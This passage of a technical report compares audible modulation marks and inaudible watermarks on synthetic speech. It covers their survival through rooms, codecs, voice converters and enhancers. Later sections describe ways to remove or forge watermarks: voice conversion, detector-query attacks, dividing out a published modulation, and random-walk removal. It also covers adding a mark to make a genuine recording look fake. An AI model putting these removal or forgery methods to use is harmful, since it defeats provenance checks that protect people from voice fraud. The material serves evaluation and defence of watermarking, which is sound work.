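| 50 cm | 13% |
| 2.5 m | 4% |

If the sister holds a second phone next to the first, the copy should keep most of the mark, but a recording from across the room may lose it. The same loss affects a person listening to a smart speaker 2.5 metres away, who probably wouldn't hear a depth of 4%. A higher rate would weaken the mark further, since the factor for reflected sound is only about 0.05 at 80 Hz.

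These figures may be too pessimistic, because they describe the envelope of the whole voice. During a long vowel, a room changes the strength and timing of each harmonic and its sidebands separately. Individual frequency bands may then keep fluttering at 30 Hz but out of step, so the flutter cancels when the bands are added. The ear analyses sound in bands, and a detector could do the same by measuring each band's envelope separately and combining the results. Testing both listeners and software in a few real rooms would show how much of the mark this recovers.

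A spoken disclaimer, by contrast, should survive re-recording in a room, transmission over a phone line or compression by a codec whenever the rest of the speech remains intelligible.

### Several operations in a row

*Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) points out that recordings often go through several distortions in a row, which may make a watermark harder to detect than tests of single operations suggest. The predicted losses of the modulation mark also accumulate. If a message passes through a codec with a gain every 5 milliseconds, and someone then re-records it from 20 centimetres away with noise 10 dB below the speech, the predicted depth falls from 25% to about 18%. That is still audible in laboratory noise, but it is slightly below the 20% minimum that Schneier and Raghavan propose, so a company would have to start with more than 25% for listeners to receive 20%.

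The table compares measured results for inaudible watermarks with predictions for a modulation mark that starts at 30 Hz and 25%.

| Operation | Inaudible watermarks (measured) | Modulation mark (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone sampling rate | AudioSeal: 99.9% of bits correct; streaming model: 50.5% (Kazempourradi and colleagues) | 25% |
| Everyday background noise | Detected: AudioSeal 99.9%, WavMark 98.3% (Juvela) | 23% if noise is 10 dB below speech |
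| White noise 20 dB below speech | LambdaMark detected in 100% of clips, 97.5% of bits correct (*LambdaMark*) | 25% |
| MP3 or Opus at 32 kilobits a second | Detected: AudioSeal 100%, WavMark 100% (Juvela) | Survives MP3; about 23% after a speech codec with a gain every 5 ms |
| Volume halved | LambdaMark detected in 100% of clips, 99.7% of bits correct (*LambdaMark*) | 25% |
| Slow automatic gain control | No measurement here; predicted to survive | 25% |
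| 10% change in speed | Bits wrong: Audiowmark 49.4%, WavMark 1.9% (Chen and colleagues) | 25%, at 27 or 33 Hz |
| Small pitch shift | All nine watermarks below 60% of bits correct (Wen and colleagues) | Survives near 30 Hz, possibly blurred |
| Re-recording at 0.5 m | WavMark and Timbre readable, most others not (Wen and colleagues) | 13% |
| Re-recording at 2.5 m | Only Timbre readable (Wen and colleagues) | 4%, perhaps more within single bands |

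## What happens to the marks when the speech is re-synthesised?

Re-synthesis builds a new waveform from a compact description of the old one, whereas a filter, an MP3 encoder or an echoing room alters the existing waveform. A mark therefore survives re-synthesis only if the description includes it. The mark can be lost even if nobody is trying to remove it. *CRAW* (2026) notes that calls, video meetings and online platforms routinely run speech through codecs, denoisers and other enhancement software. If a messaging app adopted a neural codec, it would re-synthesise every message it delivered to the sister.

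### How a neural codec rebuilds speech

A neural codec describes each short stretch of sound with a latent, which it stores as a series of entry numbers, one from each codebook. EnCodec, a widely used codec from Meta, produces 75 latents a second. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each number takes 10 bits, and 32 codebooks need 75 × 32 × 10 = 24,000 bits a second (24 kbps). Uncompressed 16-bit speech at EnCodec's sampling rate needs 384,000 bits a second.

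Quantising is a kind of rounding, and rounding can erase a watermark. Suppose one number in the description is 7.32, and a watermark raises it to 7.34. The first codebook supplies the whole number, 7, and the second supplies the nearest tenth of the remainder, 0.3. A codec that stops there rebuilds 7.3 in both cases, so the watermark is lost. A third codebook would supply the hundredths and preserve the difference. Real codebooks hold lists of numbers instead of decimal digits, but they have the same effect. The fewer codebooks a codec uses, the larger a change must be to survive.

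Training determines which features of the sound get the available bits. Developers usually score a codec on how closely its output matches the original and on whether another network can tell the output from real speech. The codec therefore learns to encode what affects those scores most, such as the words, the pitch and the broad shape of the spectrum. It tends to discard detail that listeners can't hear. The decoder still has to produce a complete waveform, so it generates plausible detail to replace what was lost.

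Some codecs are designed to produce plausible speech much more than accurate speech. According to Juvela, the developers of Mimi, which can run at only 1.1 kbps, dropped the matching score altogether. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) reports that some decoders make speech more like the clean recordings in their training data, so it sounds more natural but its spectrum moves further from the original.

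### Voice conversion and speech enhancement

A voice converter changes who seems to be speaking. *Self Voice Conversion as an Attack against Neural Audio Watermarking* (Özer, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it separates a recording into the words, the speaker's identity and, in some systems, the pitch. A decoder combines these into a new spectrogram, usually with a different speaker's identity. A neural vocoder, which is a network and not the robot-voice effect of the same name, then turns the spectrogram into a waveform. A converter has no obvious way to carry over detail that isn't part of the words, the speaker's identity or the pitch, whereas a codec with enough bits can keep almost any detail.

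Speech enhancement removes noise and other damage from recordings. Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi (2025), in *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers*, distinguish two kinds of model. Predictive models estimate the clean speech directly. Some do this with a mask, which turns down the noisy parts of the recording by multiplying each frequency at each moment by a number between 0 and 1. Generative models learn what clean speech is like and produce new speech that fits the noisy recording. A mask leaves much of the original waveform in place, so an inaudible watermark is more likely to survive a mask than a generative model.

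### Watermarks added to the waveform

In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly and colleagues tested five watermarks, including AudioSeal and WavMark, on 200 five-second clips of studio-quality speech. They put the clips through eight neural codecs and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1%. They chose a new threshold for each codec, which favours the watermarks, since someone running a detector in practice doesn't know what has happened to a clip.

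AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after three of the codecs and at most 1% after the other five. WavMark's detector found none after any of the eight. After the four codecs with the lowest data rates, four of the watermarks had detection rates of 7% or less. The fifth, which a vocoder adds as it builds the waveform, had rates between 2% and 44%, so the conclusion that detection falls to near zero for every watermark is slightly too strong. Software transcripts of the speech changed by no more than about 1% of characters, and its predicted quality stayed above 4.5 out of 5.

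O'Reilly and colleagues attribute the failures to how little the watermarks change the speech. Post-hoc watermarks are often 20 to 30 dB below the speech and don't alter its pitch, pronunciation or timing, which are what a speech codec has to preserve. Putting the watermark inside a vocoder doesn't help much if the developers still train the vocoder to match the original waveform.

The evidence on enhancement is mixed. O'Reilly and colleagues' generative denoiser reduced detection of all five watermarks to 4% or less. But in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre watermarks all kept about 99% or more of their bits after processing by two predictive enhancers. The difference between generative and predictive models may explain these results, although the tests also differed in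 how noisy the recordings were.

Voice conversion did the most consistent damage. Özer and colleagues used two converters to rebuild speech in the speaker's own voice, then tried to read five watermarks. The bit error rates were between 49% and 54%, no better than guessing. Conversion barely affected transcription accuracy. The software got 11.4% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 11.5% to 12.0% in the converted ones.

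Two of the five watermarks, Timbre and VoiceMark, did much better when a vocoder rebuilt the waveform from the recording's own spectrogram. VoiceMark's bit error rate in that case was only 2% to 6%. A converter also replaces the spectrogram, and VoiceMark failed after conversion even though its designers built it to survive voice cloning.

### Watermarks placed inside a codec

DeltaMark and NeuMark put the watermark in the codec's representation of the speech. Brulec and colleagues compared DeltaMark with AudioSeal on 2,000 three-second clips. After one pass through EnCodec at 24 kbps, both detectors found almost every marked clip. After four passes, DeltaMark's detector still found 89.3%, while AudioSeal's found 11.2%. WavMark's detector found none even after one pass.

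The comparison somewhat favours DeltaMark. Brulec and colleagues fixed its threshold in advance, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, but after four passes the actual rate was 2.8%. AudioSeal's was zero, so it would have found more marked clips with a lower threshold. A rate of 2.8% is also too high for general screening. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, 100 of them synthetic, DeltaMark would correctly flag about 89 and wrongly flag about 2,800.

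The message in a DeltaMark watermark is lost more easily than the watermark itself. After four passes, the detector recovered all 16 bits from only 24.6% of the clips, though the figure for AudioSeal was even lower, at 0.6%.

Brulec and colleagues also trained a version of DeltaMark without using a codec. After four passes, its detector found 87.0% of marked clips, with a false positive rate of 2.7%, but recovered the whole message from only 4.4%. Placing the watermark in the latents therefore accounts for most of the gain in detection, and training with the codec mainly protects the message.

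Brulec and colleagues acknowledge that using EnCodec both to add the watermark and to test it is a favourable case. They also tried two codecs that were not used to train DeltaMark. After the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), the detector found 96.5% to 99.5% of marked clips, depending on the codec's setting, with a false positive rate of at most 0.4%. After TiCodec, it found 6.9% of marked clips.

AudioSeal's detector found the watermark in 55% to 91% of clips after DAC in this test, but O'Reilly and colleagues and Juvela both report 100%. Both studies used other codec settings and adjusted the detection threshold for each test, while Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal's standard output. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same watermark and codec.

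Wu, Huang and Toda trained NeuMark with EnCodec and tested it on 2,620 recordings. They report a detection score that averages the detector's confidence on marked and unmarked speech, where 0.5 means it can't tell them apart and 1 is perfect. The score is not a true positive rate, and they give no false positive rate. A modest score doesn't necessarily mean the watermark is damaged, since Timbre scores only 0.70 on untouched speech, where its decoder reads every bit correctly.

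| Test | AudioSeal's score | NeuMark's score | NeuMark's bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, three data rates | 0.61–0.84 | 0.89–0.98 | 92–99% |
| DAC, two versions | 0.60–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 | 100% |
| WavTokenizer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 54% |

The table shows the more robust of NeuMark's two versions. Neither DAC nor WavTokenizer was part of its training, and its robustness carries over to DAC but not to WavTokenizer. Wu, Huang and Toda think WavTokenizer's single codebook leaves little room for a watermark once it has encoded the essentials of the speech.

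Both designs reduce the sound quality of a finished recording, and this version of NeuMark scores lower on PESQ than the other, at 2.32 against 2.50.

### Do the gains carry over to other codecs?

Juvela studied this directly by training the same watermark seven times, changing only the codecs used. The watermark carries no message. A modified DAC decoder adds it, and a retrained version of the forensic detector AASIST looks for it. The table gives the detection rates for four of the seven versions, again at a false positive rate of 1%. Bold figures are for codecs used to train that version.

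| Codec in the test | Trained with EnCodec | Trained with Mimi | Trained with SNAC | Trained with Mimi and SNAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | **99.7%** | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| DAC | 6.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.2% | 28.1% | 57.0% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec | 1.9% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Mimi | 1.1% | **96.7%** | 45.0% | **83.6%** |
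| SNAC | 0.9% | 2.3% | **96.8%** | **80.0%** |

The watermark trained with EnCodec survived EnCodec and almost nothing else, and it failed even on most untouched clips. Training with Mimi and SNAC, which both ran at about 1 kbps, worked much better. Juvela suggests that such a low bitrate forces the watermark into a more essential part of the speech, which other codecs also preserve.

However, the version trained with Mimi almost disappeared after SNAC, so surviving one very efficient codec doesn't guarantee surviving another. Even the version trained with both fell to 51% after two randomly chosen codecs in a row. It also did much worse than AudioSeal in echoing rooms, with only 25.4% detection. Juvela did not test enhancers or vocoders.

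The loss in quality was small. In a listening test, 26 people compared marked clips with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. The version trained with both codecs averaged −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.30, so the listeners showed no clear preference. Robustness to codecs therefore doesn't have to reduce quality as much as the results for DeltaMark and NeuMark suggest, at least for a watermark without a message.

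*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* tested a louder watermark, shaped to resemble speech, on a codec and a denoiser not used in its training. The watermark kept 93% of its bits through the codec and 92% through the denoiser. But when the researchers matched each decoded message to the closest one in the test set, they picked the wrong recording about a quarter of the time. That is a serious problem if the message is meant to identify who generated the speech.

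Generation-time watermarks may transfer better across codecs. Milis and colleagues tested their token watermark on conversational speech from Moshi after passing it through EnCodec, DAC, SpeechTokenizer and FACodec. They measured the watermark's strength as −log₁₀ p, where p is the probability that unmarked speech would score as high by chance, so a threshold of 2 corresponds to a false positive rate of 1%. The average was 42.5 before the codecs and between 32.6 and 40.1 after them, even though the method involves no training against any of them. The exact probabilities depend on a simplified statistical model, and an average doesn't show how many clips fell below the threshold. Still, the averages are far above it, and SpeechTokenizer and FACodec are two of the codecs that erased AudioSeal.

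Liu and colleagues compared eight systems, including two versions of their own design, THRIVE, which puts a 16-bit message into speech during generation. THRIVE kept 87.6% of its bits on average after codecs, vocoders and enhancers. Groot, an older generation-time watermark, kept between 69% and 98% of its bits after five codecs and seven vocoders. Groot can be detected with a lower percentage of matching bits because its message is 100 bits long. Unmarked speech matches a given 100-bit message in about 50 places, and in 63 or more less than 1% of the time, so Groot's detector needs only 63% of the bits to match. With 16 bits, a false positive rate below 1% requires 14 matches, or 88%.

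On that basis, Liu and colleagues report detection rates of at least 91% for Groot after every codec and vocoder. Those rates almost exactly match what the average bit accuracy would produce if every bit had the same independent chance of error. If the errors are concentrated in certain clips, the true rates will be lower. The test used one speaker, and a company would have to retrain Groot to change the message. The result is still a reason to think that long messages, or repeated short ones, can make up for much of the damage.

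### What re-synthesis does to an audible mark

The proposed modulation mark is audible, so a codec that reproduces voices faithfully should keep it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the mark remains after a neural codec, converter or enhancer processes the voice, so the predictions below rest on indirect evidence, some of it discouraging.

The closest measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested which patterns survive re-synthesis. They modulated 20 one-second clips at 5 and 10 Hz, with a depth equivalent to about 0.028, and passed them through seven models. They compared the change the modulation made to the spectrogram before and after each model. A score of 1 means the change kept its shape, and 0 means what came out was unrelated to it. For the 10 Hz modulation, the average score was 0.98 after the two enhancers, 0.81 after the two vocoders and 0.31 after the three codecs.

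The low score for codecs may be a poor guide to how well an audible mark survives, because a modulation depth of 0.028 is far too shallow for people to hear. The score is s ÷ √(s² + n²), where s is the part of the modulation that survives and n is the unrelated change that accompanies it. At a score of 0.31, n is about three times s. A modulation of 25% is about nine times as deep as 0.028. If s grew in proportion and n stayed the same, the score would rise to about 0.94. This rough prediction assumes that codecs handle 30 Hz as they handle 10 Hz.

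The high score for enhancers is less reassuring than it looks. Enhancers have to preserve modulation near the rate of syllables, which is close to 5 or 10 Hz but well below 30 Hz.

A codec with a very low data rate may also lose the roughness. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt speech from 17 codecs using only the first few codebooks, then added more. At each step, software judged traits of the speaker. It could recognise the speaker's sex from the earliest codebooks, but voice quality, which includes "raspy", "guttural" and "vocal fry", was among the traits that needed the most codebooks. This is only a hint that a low-rate codec would lose a rasp before it lost the words, because the voice quality category also covers loudness and rhythm, and the judges were not human.

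Re-synthesis could also turn the mark into a different kind of roughness. Vocoders of the 2010s generated every voiced sound from perfectly regular pulses, and *Analysing Shortcomings of Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis* (2018) explains that they turned creaky voices into hoarse ones. If a modern network did something similar to a 30 Hz flutter, listeners might think the speaker had a cold, and a detector would no longer find a sharp peak at 30 Hz.

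Whether an enhancer removes the mark probably depends on what its developers trained it to repair. If they trained it only on clean speech with added background noise, it was not trained to correct a fluttering voice and may leave the flutter in. If they also trained it to repair speech damaged by bad connections, it may have learned to smooth out fluctuations similar to the mark. The models that Hou and colleagues tested measure the spectrum every 8 milliseconds, about four times in each 30 Hz cycle, which is frequently enough to flatten at least part of the modulation.

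Hou and colleagues trained two speech enhancers on healthy Spanish speakers and tested them on 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 without. The predictive model raised the PESQ scores of noisy recordings by 0.63 points for the patients and 0.89 for the others, and the generative model raised them by 0.31 and 0.52. Both enhancers therefore helped the patients' recordings less, but the scores don't measure whether the patients' voices came out sounding more typical.

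Networks can learn to do that. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) describes systems trained to convert the speech of people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak, into typical speech. An enhancer's developers could presumably train it to preserve the mark instead, by including modulated voices among the clean examples it learns to reproduce.

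Voice conversion will probably remove most of the modulation, because a regular flutter is not part of the words or the pitch. Some of it might survive as slight hoarseness if the software treats it as a feature of the speaker. Transcribing the speech and having a new voice read the transcript discards any mark in the original signal.

A spoken disclaimer should survive codecs, enhancers and converters, since all of them aim to preserve the words. Transcription results from O'Reilly and colleagues and from Özer and colleagues support this. An earcon is less certain to survive, because codecs and converters designed for speech may distort a musical tone. Lee and colleagues found that codecs preserve even human non-verbal sounds unevenly: laughter is recognisable from earlier codebooks than sneezing is.

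## What changes when someone sets out to remove or fake a mark?

Ordinary processing damages a mark by accident, but an adversary can choose the operation that harms the mark most and the speech least, and can try again if it fails. An adversary's chances of success depend largely on what they know about the mark and whether they can check their results.

### An early benchmark

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AudioMarkBench*, tested AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre against 15 kinds of alteration, which they sorted by the attacker's access:

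- In the no-box setting, he knows nothing about the watermark and has no detector. The 12 alterations here are common edits such as filtering, added noise and compression.
- In the black-box setting, he can submit clips to the detector and see its answers, but not how it works. There are two attacks of this kind.
- In the white-box setting, he has the detector's network and can calculate how any change to a clip would affect its output. There is one such attack.

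The researchers tested each attack for both removal and forgery, using 40,000 five-second clips for the common edits and a few hundred for the other attacks. They set the detectors' thresholds to keep both error rates below 1% on untouched audio. They measured quality with ViSQOL, a program that predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as good.

| Attacker's access | Removal | Forgery |
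|---|---|---|
| No-box | Opus and two neural codecs often succeeded at good quality; filters, echo and time stretching mostly failed | Almost never succeeded, except by coarse rounding that damaged the sound |
| Black-box | Succeeded at good quality against WavMark and Timbre, given enough queries | Succeeded only with a large loss of quality |
| White-box | Succeeded on every clip at good quality | Often succeeded at good quality |

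Juvela's detector found both AudioSeal and WavMark in every clip after Opus compression at 32 kilobits a second. Liu, Guo and colleagues' result for Opus looks worse, possibly because they also used lower data rates and kept the thresholds they had chosen for clean audio.

AudioSeal's resistance to black-box removal depended on which of its outputs the detector used. After 10,000 rounds of queries, an attacker could defeat a detector that checked the message bits while keeping audio quality at around 4 on the ViSQOL scale. When the detector used AudioSeal's separate presence score, quality stayed below 3. A company that only needs to know whether its watermark is present is therefore better off using the presence score.

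### Later attacks need less access

Later attacks that use no detector are more effective than trying codecs and hoping one works, which the benchmark suggested was the only option without a detector. Özer and colleagues made five watermarks unreadable with voice converters. *SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) needed neither a detector nor matching pairs of marked and unmarked recordings. Averaged over four watermarks, its attack succeeded 92% of the time on one speech collection and 96% on another, and speech recognition software could still transcribe most of the words.

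*ScrambleMark* (2026) reports high success against academic and commercial watermarks, again without querying a detector. It also reports substantially better sound quality than earlier attacks that regenerate the speech. The commercial results suggest that a closed detector, which *AWARE* relies on, offers less protection than its developers hoped.

Defenders have no universal detector. *VoxWatermark* trained a single detector to recognise several kinds of watermark without relying on each watermark's own detector. On kinds it hadn't seen in training, it scored a marked clip higher than an unmarked one only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its resistance to attack also varied widely. In one test it caught 77% of marked clips after one black-box attack and 4% after another, while an older detector caught 41% and 96% respectively.

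An adversary needs no special access to attack an audible standard, because its rate, depth and formula must be public for every company to apply them. He therefore starts in the white-box setting.

### Knowing whether the mark is gone

Anyone can hear whether an audible mark is gone, but it takes a detector to be sure that an inaudible watermark has been removed.

Suppose an attack removes the watermark from 92% of clips, and a scammer sends 20 treated clips through a service that scans for it. If failures are independent, the service has a 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%, chance of catching at least one. The scammer doesn't know which clips to hold back unless he has access to the detector. If he does, he could check each clip and treat the failures again. A second attempt with the same success rate would leave the watermark on fewer than 1% of the clips. Some clips may keep the watermark after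 every attempt, but he could discard those.

This uncertainty deters someone who has a lot to lose from being caught even once, such as the maker of a fake recording of a politician. It matters less to a scammer whose victims never run a detector.

Someone who removes an audible mark by ear might leave evidence behind. Listeners can barely detect modulation of about 10% in laboratory noise, and software could probably find shallower modulation in a long recording. But because the standard is public, the remover could run the same software.

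### What a public detector gives away

The sister can check a suspicious message only if she has access to a detector, and regulators want companies to provide that access. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, companies that sign the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content must offer detection tools to users and researchers, usually for free. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, expect public detectors to become the norm. They cite Google, which already lets the public use its SynthID detector, and Anthropic, which has announced a detection service for its text watermark.

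A detector's repeated yes-or-no answers can leak information about a watermark. *VOW* (2026), a paper on detecting text watermarks, traces this danger to research done long before language models. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) calls the conflict between verifiability and security the detection dilemma. Hiding the detector's key with cryptography doesn't resolve it, because an attacker can still learn from the answers.

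How much an attacker learns depends on how detailed the detector's answer is. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured this for text by comparing attackers with different levels of access. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against one of the paper's watermarks.

| What the detector reveals | Removal by rephrasing | Forgery by changing words |
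|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 48.3% |

A yes-or-no detector was moderately useful for removing a mark but did not help with forging one. The remover could also use it to see when to stop, and so changed the text less. Detailed scores made forgery practical, and a single overall score revealed nearly as much, because an attacker can change one word and see how the score changes.

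Speech may follow the same pattern, since voice conversion can already remove a watermark without access to a detector, as rephrasing can in text. If so, a company that publishes a speech detector should make it return only yes or no. AudioSeal's public detector instead gives a probability for every sample.

### Rate limits and secret keys

A service can limit how many clips each user submits, which should help against attacks that learn from thousands of answers. *AudioMarkBench* found that watermarks held up well when attackers could make few queries. A limit does little to stop the scammer in the example above, who needs only one or two answers per clip. Lee and Chang add that an attacker can spread his queries over many accounts if he can write them all in advance. If each query depends on the last answer, he has to send them one at a time, which is slower.

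The service could also look for repeated submissions of nearly identical clips. But *VOW* hides the user's text from the detection service to protect privacy, so the service can't spot related queries. A speech detector would face the same choice between protecting privacy and spotting repeated attempts. The sister may not want to upload a private message, but without access to her clip, the service can't distinguish her from someone testing his twentieth attempt at removal.

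Another defence, from Milis and colleagues, splits a text watermark between two keys, one public and one secret. An attacker who uses the public detector to guide their edits damages the public half more than the secret half, and the company can test for the imbalance. The method is less useful against general rewriting, which weakens both halves equally, and against attackers who know about the test and stop early. But if an attacker stops as soon as the public detector no longer finds the watermark, enough of it often remains for the company's own detector to find.

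Splitting a speech watermark would make public detection less sensitive. In the spread-spectrum example, the detector summed 10,000 values, and the watermark contributed five times as much as the speech. If the public key covers half the values, the watermark contributes 250 to the sum and the speech typically 71, so the ratio falls to 3.5. The sister would need a clip twice as long to match the full detector's accuracy.

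Working with images, Lee and Chang first used a prepared batch of queries to break an earlier defence that applied the same secret transformation to every image. They then designed a watermark with a fresh secret for each image, and proved that no efficient attacker with such a batch does noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large (3 dB stronger). The guarantee covers only limited changes to an image, so an equivalent for speech wouldn't necessarily stop a voice converter.

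### Reversing a published modulation

The modulation multiplies the voice by 1 + m cos(2πft), so dividing by the same factor restores the original. This works at the proposed depths because the factor never reaches zero. In full ring modulation the factor does reach zero, and division can't recover the sound at those instants.

Real recordings complicate the division. A codec may alter the modulation, and a room adds reflections whose modulation is out of step with that of the direct sound, so a single division can't correct both. But partial removal may be enough. If listeners can't hear a depth below 10%, the remover only has to cancel three-fifths of a 25% mark. The original proposal by Schneier and Raghavan includes no removal test, and nobody else seems to have published one, so it is still only a prediction that the mark is easy to remove.

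A company could make its modulation harder to reverse by varying the rate unpredictably. That would also blur the sharp peak that makes the mark easy for software to detect, and an attacker could still try to track the changes in the envelope. An effect that discards information is harder to undo. For example, the intonation that a vocoder removes can't be calculated from what remains, though a voice converter could supply a plausible replacement.

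*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that ends with a sentence saying an AI wrote it. This mark, the written equivalent of a spoken disclaimer, works until someone deletes it.

### A fair test of removal

Wen et al. and *AudioMarkBench* both count an attack on an inaudible watermark as successful if it removes the watermark while preserving the audio quality. This criterion is reasonable when the marked clip already sounds the way the attacker wants.

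Removing an audible mark's modulation makes the voice sound better, so a limit on quality loss doesn't deter the attacker. A program that measures similarity to the marked clip could even score a perfect removal as damage, because the sound has changed.

A measure that suits both kinds of mark is how often the intended reader still detects the mark:

D(c) = the share of marked clips that the reader flags after the most effective attack that changes the speech by no more than c

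The reader is a person listening for the modulation or a program checking for the watermark. Both should have the same false positive rate on unmarked clips put through the same processing. The change c is the difference between the attacked clip and the speech before marking, so c = 0 when either mark is removed perfectly. The differences that matter to a fraudster are how many words people miss and whether they still recognise the speaker, so researchers could measure those and report D for several levels of each.

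Researchers can adjust a detection program's threshold, and they can do something similar with listeners. If listeners rate from 1 to 6 how confident they are that a voice is synthetic, researchers can choose the cut-off that gives the false positive rate they want. The unmarked clips should include hoarse speakers and bad phone lines. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 judgements without a false alarm, so 5% may be a more realistic target for listeners.

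Against an attacker who knows the method, the modulation's detection rate would probably be close to its false positive rate, even at a very small c. Inaudible watermarks can do just as badly. In the white-box test, Liu, Guo and colleagues' attack made all three undetectable with a disturbance 20 dB below the speech. The marks may differ more when nobody attacks them, but the modulation's detection rate would then depend on how often listeners recognise it, which nobody has measured.

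### Putting a mark on real speech

*Yours or Mine?* (2025) tested an attack that replaces a recording's inaudible watermark with another. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time at three levels of attacker knowledge about the watermark. Forging a watermark had earlier looked much harder than removing one, because the attackers in *AudioMarkBench*, using a different attack, needed the detector's network to forge one well.

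Watermarks can also mislead forensic detectors that aren't designed to look for them. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) notes that Chatterbox, an open-source speech generator, watermarks every clip it produces. If a detector is trained on fake speech that carries watermarks and real speech that doesn't, it may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery. Someone can then make a real voice look fake by adding the watermark, or help a fake pass by removing it. Neither attack worked on a detector trained on clean audio, so developers can avoid the problem by choosing training data carefully.

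Forging the modulation takes no skill, and the forged mark misleads listeners directly. If a politician who regrets a genuine recording circulates a copy with the buzz added, people who have learned what the buzz means will take it as evidence that the recording is fake.

Suppose a recording of a politician circulates in two copies, one with the buzz that marks synthetic speech and one without. The politician could say that the speech is fake and someone removed the mark, while his opponents say that it is genuine and someone added the mark. Because both are easy to do, the two copies would sound the same in either case. A signed record from the device that made the recording could help, as could an earlier copy with a trustworthy date.

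If an inaudible watermark's message names a company, investigators can ask that company to check whether its records show that it generated the speech. The audible modulation is the same for every company, so investigators can't use it to tell which one to ask.

### Could any watermark resist every attack?

Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether an output is still good and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping it good.

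The attack is a random walk in which the attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the quality hasn't fallen, and repeats. The proof requires that such steps can connect any good output to any other, and that after enough of them the result no longer depends on the starting point. The final output then doesn't depend on the secret key either, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags unmarked material. A watermark with a low false positive rate can cover only a small share of all good outputs, so a long enough walk almost certainly ends at one the detector doesn't flag.

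The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, and the average detection scores fell below the usual cut-off for a 5% false positive rate. They used GPT-4 to compare the texts before and after the attack, and it rated the originals only slightly better.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, reply that the assumptions fail in practice. After up to 1,000 changes, language models could still identify which of two starting texts each altered text came from, so the result of the walk still depended on where it began. The best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with people. The attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts on average, and from about 10% once human reviewers excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

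The first finding weakens the proof more than the attack, because a text can lose its watermark long before it loses all resemblance to the original. Changing one sentence at a time removed one of the watermarks from 75% of texts, a figure that fell to 49% after human review. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested only three watermarks with a small group of reviewers, and they note that better automatic judges could make the attacks more effective.

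*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises a related objection for computer programs. An attacker may need to do a great deal of work to check that an altered program still does what it should, and so have no efficient way to judge its quality.

Neither objection is as strong for speech. An attacker can check a clip by listening to it, and transcription software can check the words automatically. Many slightly different waveforms also carry the same sentence in the same voice, so the attacker is unlikely to run out of small changes to try. The assumptions therefore seem at least as plausible for speech as for text, though nobody appears to have tested the random walk on speech watermarks. An attacker has little reason to use it, since a voice converter can remove the watermark in one pass.

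Zhang and colleagues still see a use for weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. They can trace exact copies and make misuse more expensive or inconvenient. A weak watermark could identify the message the sister received if nobody along the way had tried to remove the mark.

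## How short a clip still gives the mark away?

A clip cut from a longer recording contains less of the mark, so a detector or a listener has less evidence to use. The shortest clip that still reveals the mark depends on how strong the mark is, how many false positives the user can tolerate, and whether the detector has to search the clip for the mark's location.

### Why longer clips are easier

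As in the spread-spectrum example, the watermark's contribution to the score grows in proportion to the clip's length, while the speech's contribution grows only with the square root of the length. So if the scores of marked and unmarked speech are d standard deviations apart after one second, they are d√t apart after t seconds.

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for unmarked clips and d√t for marked ones, where t is the clip's length in seconds. A false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33. If d is 2, the detector finds about 37% of marked one-second clips. At four seconds the mean score for marked clips rises to 4, and the detector finds about 95% of them.

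| Clip length | Separation | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.0 | 37% | 4% |
| 2 s | 2.8 | 69% | 19% |
| 4 s | 4.0 | 95% | 61% |
| 8 s | 5.7 | over 99.9% | 97% |

To find 95% of marked clips, the detector needs ((z + 1.64) ÷ d)² seconds of audio, where z is the detection threshold and d is the strength of the mark. That is 3.9 seconds at a false positive rate of 1%, 7.2 seconds at 0.01% and 10.2 seconds at one in a million. Doubling the strength of the mark cuts the time needed to a quarter.

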